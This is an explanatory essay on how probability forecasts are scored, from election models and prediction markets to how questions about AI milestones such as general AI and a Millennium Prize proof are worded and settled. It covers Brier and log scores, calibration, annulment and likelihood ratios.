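# Scoring election forecasts, and what it teaches about judging forecasts of one-time AI events

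## What it means to score a probability

A probability forecast is a stated chance, between 0 and 1, that a defined event will happen by a defined date. Meteorologists have long issued such forecasts for rain. Since 2008, American news sites have published them for presidential and congressional elections, reporting in October, for example, that a candidate has a 70% chance of winning in November. People now also estimate the chance that an artificial intelligence (AI) program will reach a given score on a test by 2028, or that AI will cause a disaster within the century.

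Statisticians know how to grade long runs of forecasts, and their methods work well for rain, where forecasts can be checked every day. An American presidential election happens only once every four years, and some of the AI events that people worry about most could happen only once. Elections fall between these two cases, and they have a public record, competing forecasters and an ongoing debate over whether anyone can tell a good forecaster from a lucky one.

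### What a 70% forecast claims

You can check a forecast of 21 degrees with a thermometer, but the statistician David Spiegelhalter remarks in *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist* (Scientific American, 2024) that there is no "probability-ometer" for checking a 70% chance of rain. The day turns out wet or dry, and neither result can be compared directly with 0.7. In the interpretation he prefers, the forecaster is grouping this day with all the other days they give 70%, and expects rain on about 70% of the days in that group.

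On this reading, one outcome cannot show that a forecast was right or wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 0.7 probability of winning and the candidate loses. The forecaster expected a loss three times in ten, so this loss does not prove the forecast wrong, and a win would not have proved it right. Only a forecast of exactly 0 or 1 can be proved wrong by a single event. A single result can still be evidence for one forecaster over another, by an amount that depends on how far apart their probabilities were.

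The vagueness of words is a good reason to use numbers despite their drawbacks. In 1961 President Kennedy's military advisers judged that a planned invasion of Cuba had a 30% chance of success. According to Spiegelhalter, the report that reached Kennedy described this as "a fair chance". The invasion at the Bay of Pigs went ahead and failed. We can't judge how accurate "a fair chance" was. A single 30% forecast is also hard to judge, but with a hundred of them we could check whether about 30 of the events happened.

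### The Brier score and the log score

To grade a forecast, take the stated probability p and write the outcome as y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The two scores in common use are these:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Log score = ln p if the event happened, ln(1 − p) if it did not

A lower Brier score is better, and a higher log score is better. The log score is always zero or negative, since it is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. For a forecast of 0.7, with some others for comparison, the two formulas give:

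| Forecast | Brier score, event happens | Brier score, event does not happen | Log score, event happens | Log score, event does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | minus infinity |

Both scores have variants. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, who introduced the squared score, added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his original version runs from 0 to 2 and is double the one above. Many statisticians put a minus sign before the log score so that lower is better there too. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) do this in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, and they note that two well-known public forecasting sites use different scores: Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the log score.

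Why square the error, when one could simply take the distance between forecast and outcome? Brier's concern was with cheating. A forecaster who knows the scoring formula may study the formula instead of the weather, and Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that nobody could improve by "hedging" or "playing the system". The squared error has this property, and two lines of algebra show it. Let q be the probability that the forecaster really believes and p the one they state. The Brier score they expect to receive is

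q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on what the forecaster states. The term (p − q)² is zero when they state what they believe and positive otherwise. Someone who believes 0.7 and says so expects a score of 0.21. If they say 0.9, they expect 0.25, and if they say 1, they expect 0.30. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster's expected score is best when they state the probability they believe. The log score is also proper.

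Absolute error, the plain distance between forecast and outcome, does not reward forecasters for reporting what they believe. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, sets this as an exercise. A forecaster who believes 0.7 and says 0.7 expects an absolute error of 0.42, but can lower it to 0.30 by saying 1. A tournament scored this way would lead people to forecast 0 or 1 even when they believed neither.

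A proper scoring rule gives honest forecasts the best score only on average, so it gives weak protection against exaggeration on a single event. Suppose an event has a 0.7 chance of happening, and one forecaster says 0.7 while another says 0.99. Seven times in ten the event happens and the exaggerator gets the better score, 0.0001 against 0.09. The other three times the exaggerator does far worse. Over a hundred such events, the honest forecaster will almost certainly come out ahead.

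Proper scores can also disagree about which forecaster is better. Suppose nine of ten events happen, and one forecaster gave every event a probability of 0.99 while another gave every event 0.8. The first has the slightly better average Brier score, 0.098 against 0.100. The second has the better average log score, −0.36 against −0.47, because the log score heavily penalizes the one 0.99 forecast that fails. Waghmare and Ziegel observe that such disagreements between imperfect forecasters can persist even with unlimited data, so whoever runs the comparison has to choose a score that suits its purpose. Someone concerned about forecasters who dismiss unlikely dangers has a reason to prefer the log score.

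### Calibration, discrimination and baselines

An average score combines two abilities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination is how much higher the forecaster's probabilities are for events that happen than for events that do not.

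A forecaster can have perfect calibration and no discrimination. Brier's own example had ten forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who had said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts would not have helped anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. A forecaster can also discriminate perfectly and be badly calibrated. Someone who said 60% on each of the three wet days and 40% on each of the seven dry ones would have separated the wet days from the dry ones without a mistake, but their calibration would be poor because it always rained when they said 60% and never when they said 40%.

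The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split an average Brier score into these parts. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, set out the formula: the score equals uncertainty, plus miscalibration, minus discrimination. Uncertainty here is the score of a "base rate judge", who always states the overall frequency. It belongs to the events and is the same for every forecaster. For the ten occasions with three wet ones:

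| Forecaster | Uncertainty | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Always says 30% | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Says 60% on wet days, 40% on dry | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.16 |

The forecaster with the worst calibration in the table has the best score. So when election forecasters say they are "well calibrated", as they often do, that is weaker evidence of good forecasting than it seems.

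The person who always says 30% is an example of a baseline, a simple forecast that a forecaster should beat. Skill is improvement on a baseline, and a common measure of it is 1 minus the forecaster's Brier score divided by the baseline's. The ten real forecasts in Brier scored 0.19 on his doubled scale, or 0.095 on the modern one. That is a 55% improvement on always saying 30%, the base rate, and a 62% improvement on always saying 50%, which scores 0.25 whatever happens.

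How good a forecast looks therefore depends a good deal on the baseline. The base rate is also harder to beat than it seems, since nobody knew beforehand that it would rain three times in ten. A forecaster working from past records might have used 20%, and would have scored 0.22. In elections, the baseline might be a coin flip, a plain average of the polls, or the rule that each state votes as it did last time. A forecaster who named the winner in 1964, 1972 or 1984 would have comfortably beaten a coin flip. But those elections were landslides, which are easy to predict, as Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020) point out in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*.

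### How forecasters predict elections

Political scientists published election forecasts long before news sites did, with studies going back to the 1970s. They based these forecasts on what the field calls the fundamentals, meaning the state of the economy, the president's approval rating, and how long the president's party has held office. According to Gelman and colleagues' summary of the findings, the candidate of the party in power tends to do better when growth is strong and approval is high, and worse when the party is seeking a third term in a row. Such a forecast needs no polls of the race and can be published months before the election.

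Other forecasters start from the polls. They average many surveys, giving more weight to recent or better ones, and correct for pollsters whose results persistently lean towards one party. A polling average describes current opinion. To turn it into a forecast, the modeller has to account for how much opinion may still change and how wrong the polls may be. Errors in state polls have been about twice the stated margin. Most public forecasts now combine polls with fundamentals, and rely more on the polls as election day approaches.

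Either method yields a predicted vote share with a spread around it, which determines the win probability. Readers often confuse the vote share with the win probability. In September 2020 *The Economist* forecast that Joe Biden would get 54% of the two-party vote and gave him an 87% chance of victory. Gelman and colleagues show roughly how the first number leads to the second. If Biden needed 51.7% of the vote to carry the electoral college, and the forecast share had a standard deviation of 2 points, the threshold was 1.15 standard deviations below the forecast and his chance of winning was 0.875. Lowering the predicted share by half a point reduces the chance to about 0.82, while raising the standard deviation to 3 points instead reduces it to below 0.8. Two competent forecasters with the same polls can therefore publish quite different probabilities because of small differences in how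 far they trust the polls.

These forecasts reached a mass audience in 2008, when Nate Silver started the website FiveThirtyEight. Silver predicted that Barack Obama would win the popular vote by 6.1 points and take around 350 electoral votes. Obama won by 7.3 points and took 365 (Reuning and Dooley 2024). According to the Columbia Journalism Review, rivals followed, including *The New York Times*, PredictWise and Daily Kos, and the older Princeton Election Consortium drew more attention. In 2016 most of them favoured Hillary Clinton over Donald Trump. One forecaster who had given Clinton a 98% chance of winning later wrote for the Center for Politics that marketing such forecasts to the general public was "at best a disservice".

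Forecasting continued, and by 2024 Reuning and Dooley counted at least seven models. FiveThirtyEight moved from the *Times* to ESPN and then to ABC News, which closed it in March 2025. *The FiveThirtyEight Archives Have Gone Poof* reports that ABC News took the site's archived articles offline in May 2026, removing part of the record that anyone checking the old forecasts would use. In *A field guide to 2026 election forecasts*, Rakich (2026) found more sites than ever offering predictions for the 2026 midterms, including Split Ticket and Decision Desk HQ. Betting exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket also publish probabilities, but theirs come from the prices bettors pay rather than from a statistical model.

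### One-shot events in AI

A one-shot event is one that can happen only once, or for the first time only once, so there is no series of similar cases. Many AI forecasts concern such events, which come in two sorts that differ greatly in how they can be scored. One sort is the milestone, a defined AI achievement that people can observe when it happens, such as a benchmark score or a solved problem. If someone gives a probability of 0.7 to a program passing a certain test by the end of 2028, then in January 2029 the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.09 if the program passed or 0.49 if it didn't, and the same person may have made thirty other forecasts that year.

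We can't score forecasts of an AI catastrophe in time to choose between them. Suppose one person gives a 20% chance that AI will destroy humanity before 2100, and another gives 1%. If it happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If it doesn't, the two will get Brier scores of 0.04 and 0.0001, but not until 2100, and those scores will reflect only one outcome.

Election forecasts and AI forecasts share three difficulties. First, there are few events to score, a problem that *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024) examines for presidential elections. Second, errors are correlated. A candidate who beats the forecast in North Dakota will probably beat it in South Dakota too, so fifty states provide far fewer than fifty independent tests. Similarly, a person who underrates the general pace of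 AI progress will tend to predict dates that are too late on every benchmark. Third, people dispute each other's claims to skill. In the week of the 2026 midterms, Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, wrote at length about his industry's part in forecasting them, and Nate Silver replied "Give me a break" (Boniello, 2026, *Nate Silver Brawls With Kalshi CEO Over Who Deserves Credit*).

Two further difficulties are worse for AI, and the first is that the outcomes are rarer. Presidential elections are infrequent, but each one produces a winner, and past elections supply a rough base rate. No AI catastrophe on the scale people fear has happened, so there is no obvious frequency to build a baseline from.

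The other is question resolution, which means deciding, under criteria written beforehand, whether the forecast event happened. Elections have officials who certify a result. Even so, the question can stop matching the election, as it did in July 2024, when Biden left the race after political scientists had already built models for a contest between him and Trump. Problems with resolution arise much more easily in forecasts about technology. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a 1964 prediction that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet makes that true in quite different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions.

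### Whether a unique event has a probability

Some people reject assigning probabilities to one-time events. If you draw repeatedly from an urn with 400 white balls and 600 black ones, putting the ball back each time, about 40% of the draws will be white, so "40%" refers to something you can count. Nobody can rerun the century to count how often AI destroys humanity, so these people argue that a probability for that event refers to nothing and is made up.

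Taken strictly, the objection would rule out election and weather forecasts as well as AI forecasts, since no two elections are alike and no two days have the same weather. Spiegelhalter thinks that only a limited set of situations, such as roulette wheels, shuffled cards and the inheritance of genes, come close to the ideal of endless identical repetition. Everywhere else, he regards a probability as a judgment that a person or group makes from what they know. He borrows the line "probability does not exist" from the Italian actuary Bruno de Finetti. Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “Probability Does Not Exist”*, explains that de Finetti was denying only that probability is an objective property of the world. On that view, the objector is right that the number doesn't describe a physical frequency, but wrong to conclude that it is arbitrary.

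We can test whether someone's probabilities are coherent without waiting for any event. Suppose someone gives 60% to a milestone by 2030 and 50% to the same milestone by 2035. Anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2035, so the second probability can't be lower than the first. Someone betting at these odds would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the milestone arrives by 2030, and sell for 50 cents a ticket worth a dollar if it arrives by 2035. They would lose at least 10 cents whatever happens. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician, showed in 1926 that the ordinary laws of probability follow from a person's preferences among gambles.

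*In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, a 2024 essay by Scott Alexander on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that probabilities for one-time events are useful. Everyone accepts that an expert may call a Mars landing before 2050 "unlikely", but that word covers both a 5% chance and a 25% chance. Space agencies would act differently on the two, so a number is more useful to them. Some people object that nobody knows enough about AI to give a probability. Alexander replies that a probability doesn't measure how much its author knows. The probability of heads is 50% both for a fair coin and for a coin biased in an unknown direction, and anyone who wants to know how much thought went into a number can ask.

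Alexander also claims that someone who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. This is the weakest step in the essay, because the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Someone who listed three outcomes (destruction, great harm, neither) and knew nothing about any of them would by the same reasoning give destruction a probability of one third. But little else in the essay depends on this step, since Alexander's main point is that nobody is that ignorant. People know that most technologies don't destroy the world, and also that AI is not a typical technology.

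Alexander's best argument relies on a forecaster's record over many questions. If a team's 17% forecasts come true about 17% of the time across unrelated questions, an oil trader would do better to act on its 17% for a president's impeachment than on a random number, even though that president will be impeached on those charges once or never. A skeptic may decline to call the figure a probability, so Alexander offers the word "shmrobability" and advises treating it exactly like a probability.

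From 2011, IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, ran a four-year tournament that scored forecasts on hundreds of questions about one-time events, such as changes of regime, the eurozone crisis and the spread of disease. Competitors updated their forecasts daily until the event happened or the deadline passed. As Merkle and Hartman describe, the organisers averaged the daily Brier scores within each question and then across questions, so that a question open for months counted no more than one open for a week. This method did not require any question to repeat another. However, a single base rate across wars, share prices and epidemics has no clear meaning, so Merkle and Hartman reworked the way the Brier score is split into calibration and discrimination.

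In *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* (2024), an episode of the podcast Increments, the hosts dispute each of Alexander's five arguments. The reply from bulk scoring seems sound as far as it goes, because it shows that a probability for a unique event can belong to a set of forecasts that somebody can grade. How much it supports a 20% forecast of an AI catastrophe depends on whether a forecaster's record on impeachments and epidemics carries over to such a different question. Alexander himself says that probabilities about AI are "more lightly held" than those about politics, which are more lightly held than a weather forecaster's chance of rain tomorrow.

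## Writing the question so that it can be settled

The Brier score and the log score need an outcome of 1 or 0, so nobody can score a forecast until someone has decided whether the event happened. Weather forecasters can use a rain gauge to decide whether it rained, but reasonable people can look at the same AI result and disagree about whether it meets a milestone.

### What the wording has to fix

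The writer of a question has to describe the event in terms a stranger could check and set a deadline. They also have to name the office, publication or person whose statement will decide the answer, and a substitute in case that source closes down or contradicts itself. They should list the near misses they can foresee and say whether each would count. They should make the wording final before collecting any forecasts. Anyone who edits the criteria later changes what the earlier forecasters were predicting, and anyone who edits them after seeing the outcome can choose which forecasters look skilled.

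Old forecasts often lack one of these parts. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, collected a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but the prediction didn't specify how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable. A 1972 prediction that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check. But precise wording isn't enough if nobody publishes the number needed to check the forecast. A 1967 forecast put the American population aged 14 and over at about 232 million in 2000. The researchers who checked it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted people from 15.

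Writing questions that avoid these faults is slow work, even for AI agents. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents drafted questions from news stories and company reports and added exact criteria. Other agents then checked each draft for overall quality, for ambiguity, and for whether an agent could later find the answer. Only drafts with the top mark on all three passed. Of 14,073 drafts, 1,499 remained after these checks and the removal of duplicates. Outside forecasters rated 149 of these and rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

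### Where elections have not settled cleanly

Most election questions are easy to settle because nearly everyone accepts the certified result, though the wording can still matter. In 2000 Al Gore won more votes than George W. Bush nationwide, but Bush became president after a five-week dispute over Florida. On election night the television networks called Florida for Gore, then for Bush, and then said it was undecided. A question settled by the first network call would have wrongly counted Gore as the winner of Florida.

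The betting exchange Polymarket relied on the Associated Press, Fox and NBC to settle bets on the 2024 presidential election. Lake (2024) reported in *Polymarket users who bet on the presidential election might not see payouts* that the exchange added a notice the day before the vote, saying bettors might have to wait until the inauguration for their money. The three news organisations agreed by the morning after the vote, so Polymarket didn't need the inauguration as a fallback, but including it took little effort.

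After Venezuela's presidential election of 28 July 2024, the electoral council declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition published more credible figures showing that its candidate, Edmundo González, had won. Polymarket's rules named "official information from Venezuela" as the primary source but also allowed "a consensus of credible reporting". Whoever wrote the rules apparently didn't expect the two to conflict. According to *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful*, a 2024 blog post, Maduro traded at 75% on 2 August and 57% on 5 August, and on 6 August, with $6.15 million bet, Polymarket ruled for González. CriptoNoticias reported that Polymarket had first ruled for Maduro and then put that ruling under review.

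Metaculus and Manifold also had questions on this election. Metaculus relied on results from the electoral council "or other credible sources" and ruled for Maduro. On Manifold, where people bet with play money, the winner was to be whoever the council declared, which also pointed to Maduro. A forecast of 0.8 for Maduro would therefore have a Brier score of 0.04 on Metaculus and 0.64 on Polymarket.

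The voting was over by August, so the traders who moved Maduro's price from 75% to 57% were predicting how Polymarket would rule. The post's author would have ruled for Maduro, because the rules put official information first. That seems the plainer reading, though González probably did get more votes. The conflict was foreseeable, since the United Nations had already found that Venezuela's 2018 election fell short of minimal conditions for a credible vote. A clause saying whether a declared winner counts when observers allege fraud would have prevented the dispute.

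Definitions can cause the same trouble as sources. In January 2026 American special forces seized Maduro from his compound in Caracas in a raid that killed 75 people. Polymarket ruled that the raid was not an invasion under its contract on whether the United States would invade Venezuela. Quartz reported that the contract required an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela", but President Trump had said that the United States would "run" the country. Because people can dispute intentions, the contract could instead have required something visible, such as troops holding territory for a set number of days.

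### Metaculus's questions about general AI

Nobody certifies the arrival of "general AI", a loose term for software that can do most of what a human mind can do. Metaculus therefore defines it through tests. Its question about the first "weakly general" system requires a single, unified program that can do four things:

| Clause | What the system has to do | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Pass for human in a test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Reportedly met, but the contest no longer runs |
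| Winograd schemas | Score 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | Reportedly met |
| SAT mathematics | Reach the 75th percentile of students from images of the exam, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Score reportedly met, training condition hard to verify |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Learn this Atari game from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | Outstanding |

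The "reportedly met" entries follow a count that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, made in February 2026. Blockchain News reported that he counted three of the four criteria as met, with only the Atari game left. A strict judge might not allow all three, because a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten SAT exams, and an outsider can't easily check.

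The Turing test clause has a worse problem, because it refers to the Loebner Prize, a contest last held in 2019. In the finals, judges questioned a program and a person by text for 25 minutes at a time, and a program had to fool half the judges to win silver. Metaculus's moderators have read the clause as accepting any comparable test with well-informed judges who try to expose the machine, but somebody still has to run one. A related Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), allowed no substitute. It opened two years after the last contest, and its median forecast was July 2031. Metaculus eventually ruled the question ambiguous.

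In the second half of 2026, Metaculus still listed the weakly general question as open, with a median date of 3 September 2027 from about 1,800 forecasters. Its question on a fuller "general AI", with harder tests, had a median of November 2030. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the October 2022 medians as 2028 for the weak version and 2040 for the strong one, a much wider gap. Anyone who quotes "the Metaculus date for general AI" has to say which question they mean.

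These dates are also partly predictions about when someone will run the tests. When a Manifold user opened the market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the Metaculus median for the weak version was 18 October 2025. That day passed without the question being resolved, and the median shifted to a date almost two years later even though AI kept improving. The most likely explanation is that no company has much reason to demonstrate that its model meets the remaining conditions. For example, a lab gains little by showing that a model it sells for office work can also explore every room of an Atari game.

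Metaculus's question on "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 drew a different complaint. The question describes a two-hour exam in which three expert interviewers question a machine and three graduate students from leading universities, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science. The interviewers choose questions that favour the humans, and the machine succeeds if it outscores at least two of the students. In 2024 the forecast was 96%.

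In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agreed with the 96% but called the definition "so watered down that it doesn't mean much for policy", because exam results don't even show whether AI will replace workers. Many physics graduates would fail the exam, but a government could learn that a machine had passed it and still not know what to do. The objection seems right, and it applies more to the label than to the forecast, because a reader who sees "intelligence parity, 96%" will probably imagine something much larger than an exam.

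The wording has a second gap, since nobody is obliged to hold the exam. Metaculus' *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (2016) was still open in November 2025, nearly nine years later, with a forecast of 96%. A Manifold user filled the gap in a copy with an earlier deadline, *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030*. If nobody holds the exam, the user, who has promised not to bet, will settle the market at their own probability that an existing system could pass. The market can then be settled without an exam, but in that case traders are predicting one person's opinion.

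### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students, has fixed problems, expert markers and published medal thresholds, so it seems like an ideal source for settling a forecast question. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a system had scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. The Olympiad's coordinators marked DeepMind's answers, while former medallists marked OpenAI's at the company's request.

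The difference did not matter for the question of whether any AI would reach gold by the end of 2025. The AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a website that grades public predictions about AI, counted the forecast as correct and cited DeepMind's score. If DeepMind had not taken part, OpenAI's result would have settled a looser question as a yes, but not one that required official marking. That requirement would also have mattered for a question about which company reached gold first, because OpenAI announced its result two days before DeepMind. A question that required computer-checkable proofs would have needed other evidence, because both companies' systems wrote in ordinary English.

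### "AI solves a Millennium Prize problem"

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven Millennium Prize problems. One concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and asks in essence whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it can. Suppose someone had asked in 2025 whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2026.

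The first difficulty is deciding what counts as the problem. The official description of the Navier–Stokes problem offers four statements, and a proof of any one of them is enough. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that the company's proof establishes statements C and D, both of which allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. Experts usually leave the force out when they state the problem. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* concluded that the problem "as written, is solved", but that some mathematicians might call the force a loophole.

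News reports in September would not have settled the matter. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* treated the problem as resolved, while The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* left mathematicians to decide whether a proof with an outside force met Clay's formulation. A question that relied on "credible reporting" would have had the same trouble as the Venezuelan market.

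Relying on the institute itself to settle the question has drawbacks. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians before the institute will consider a solution. A proof would have to appear in such an outlet before the end of 2027 for the institute to accept it before 2030. The institute also doesn't explain its decisions to those whose work it evaluates, and it normally keeps its deliberations private for fifty years (Clay Mathematics Institute, 2022). OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize, so a question about the award could end in "no" even if every mathematician accepted the proof.

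A question about who solved the problem is even harder to settle. OpenAI's staff gave different versions of the problem to different groups of AI agents, moved agents onto Navier–Stokes when it looked promising, and passed useful ideas between groups. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) described the paper as the joint work of mathematicians and AI models. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, alleges that OpenAI turned to the outside-force method after hearing that he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had applied it to the simpler Euler equations in unpublished work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

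Two Manifold markets show how much depends on these clauses. *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* requires either a peer-reviewed paper or official acceptance by the institute. It allows people to prompt the model but not to add any new mathematical insight. *Will some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?* does not require recognition by the institute. Under that wording, the September proof has a good case for an immediate "yes". Under the first market's wording, a judge would have to wait for publication in a journal and then decide whether anything the staff did counted as a new insight. These are readings of the two texts, not known rulings by Manifold.

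For the hypothetical question with a December 2026 deadline, a 10% forecast would get a Brier score of 0.81 if the question required only a solution to the problem as written, and 0.01 if the institute also had to accept it. A better version might read: "By 31 December 2026, a proof of any of the four official statements is public, an AI system wrote the complete argument, and the proof-checking program Lean accepts it. People may prompt and direct the system. Disputes over credit do not affect the ruling." Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but a named mathematician would still have to confirm that the statement typed into Lean is the one in Clay's description.

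### Narrow criteria and broad ones

A narrow criterion, such as an exam score, is easy to settle but can drift away from what people care about. A government would learn less from an AI system passing the parity exam than the label suggests. The weakly general question has drifted in the opposite direction. In the month when an AI system solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for about ninety years, the question was still open because its Atari game requirement had not been met.

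A broad criterion can stay close to what people are concerned about, but someone has to judge whether it has been met. The Manifold market on weak general AI by the end of 2025 was to settle "yes" if industry experts agreed that it had arrived. One commenter wanted to bet but refused those terms because they thought industry experts were biased. Another bet "no" because of the game Montezuma's Revenge, which was part of Metaculus's definition but not of the market's rules, so the two were not forecasting the same event.

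In principle, a writer can make almost any vague forecast usable by appointing a judge beforehand, though Open Philanthropy notes that this is often prohibitively expensive. A cheaper remedy is to ask a narrow question and then ask separately how much the result would mean. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* asks the second question. When Metaculus rules that general AI has arrived, the market's creator will decide whether they would call the system general. Traders gave a 76% chance that the creator would not.

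Metaculus's median implies a 50% chance that the narrow tests are met by November 2030. If there is a 24% chance that the system that meets them deserves the name, multiplying the two gives about a 12% chance of both by that date. The 12% is only an illustration, because only seven people traded on the second question and the two figures come from different times. But it is far below the 50% that a reader would take from the Metaculus page alone.

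### Annulment and partial credit

When a question can't be settled, the organisers usually annul it, which removes it from everyone's record. Estimates of how often this happens are mostly guesses. Commenters on the blog post about Venezuela estimated that between 0.3% and 5% of all markets had disputed rulings. One commenter guessed that a third of the AI questions on Metaculus and two thirds of those on Manifold had a serious ambiguity. A typical example was a benchmark question that didn't specify whether the model could search the web or take the majority answer from many attempts.

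Bosse and colleagues put Metaculus's historical annulment rate at about 8%. They estimate a rate of about 4% for their own machine-written questions, based on a sample of 100 in which a human checker would have annulled three. In one of the three, a US government shutdown had stopped data collection, and in the other two, the named source never published the figure needed.

The same check found that the automated judges had ruled wrongly on four of the 100 questions. They missed two annulments and gave the opposite answer on two others. Such errors matter most to confident forecasters. If two rulings in a hundred give the opposite answer, an event that is certain to happen has only a 98% chance of a "yes" ruling, and a forecaster who wants a good score should not go above 0.98.

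If annulments fall at random, they cost only data. They distort a record when they fall on near misses, as they tend to, because an event that plainly happened or plainly didn't rarely causes a dispute. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.8 to each of ten milestones. Six clearly arrive, two clearly don't, and two are in dispute. The record then depends on what the organisers do with the last two:

| Treatment of the two disputed cases | Success rate | Average Brier score |
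|---|---|---|
| Both count as having happened | 80% | 0.16 |
| Neither counts | 60% | 0.28 |
| One counts and the other doesn't | 70% | 0.22 |
| Both annulled | 75% | 0.19 |
| Half credit for each | 70% | 0.17 |

The forecaster said 80%, so the first row shows perfect calibration and the second shows marked overconfidence. Half credit gives the same success rate as counting one of the two as a hit, but a noticeably better Brier score. The squared error between 0.8 and 0.5 is only 0.09, whereas a hit and a miss average 0.34. Someone who said 50% would score a perfect 0 on a half-credit case and 0.25 on a hit or a miss. Records that include partial credit therefore look better than records that don't, and the two should not be compared.

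The *State of AI Report*, an annual review that ends with about ten predictions for the following year, shows how much the treatment of partly correct forecasts can change a score. It has graded 69 of its forecasts as 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The success rate is 48% if only full hits count, 57% if partials get half credit, and 59% if partials are dropped. For the 2025 predictions alone, with two hits, five partials and three misses, the rate is 20% counting only full hits or 45% with half credit. The report never edits a prediction after publishing it, which is good practice, but it grades its own work. It defines a partial as a prediction that was right in direction but failed a specific condition, which would be a miss under criteria fixed in advance.

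Unsettled questions can distort a record too. The AI Forecast Ledger counts only settled forecasts. In August 2026, five of its twelve had settled, and one of those was a hit. Counting this way can inflate a record, because a forecast that something will happen by 2030 can come true in 2027 but can't fail until 2030. Suppose someone makes ten such forecasts at 50% each, and three have come true by 2028. A ledger of settled forecasts then shows three out of three, even if the other seven later fail. To avoid this, a scorer can group forecasts by deadline and score each group only after its deadline has passed.

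## What a single result can tell you

Once the organisers have ruled on a question, anyone can compare the forecasts. A single result can favour one forecaster over another, and the likelihood ratio measures how strongly.

### The likelihood ratio

To calculate the ratio, take the probability that one forecaster gave to what actually happened and divide it by the probability that another forecaster gave:

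likelihood ratio = A's probability for the outcome ÷ B's probability for the outcome

A ratio of 1 gives no reason to prefer either forecaster. A ratio of 10 means the outcome was ten times as likely under A's forecast as under B's.

Nevins recalls in *Got Election Anxiety?* that FiveThirtyEight gave Donald Trump a 28.6% chance of beating Hillary Clinton in 2016. HuffPost's model gave Clinton 98%, which left about 2% for Trump. Trump won, so the result favoured FiveThirtyEight by about 14 to 1 (28.6 to 2). If Clinton had won, the result would have favoured HuffPost by only about 1.4 to 1 (98 to 71.4).

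Natalie Jackson, who built the HuffPost model, explained for the Center for Politics how it became so certain. She had resisted adding sources of error that she considered subjective, so the model's uncertainty depended mainly on how many days were left. As election day approached, Clinton's chance rose from 84% in early October to 98%, even though some polls showed the race getting closer. If the model had stayed at 84%, FiveThirtyEight's final forecast would have come out ahead by only 1.8 to 1 instead of 14 to 1, so most of the gap came from one decision about how to model polling error.

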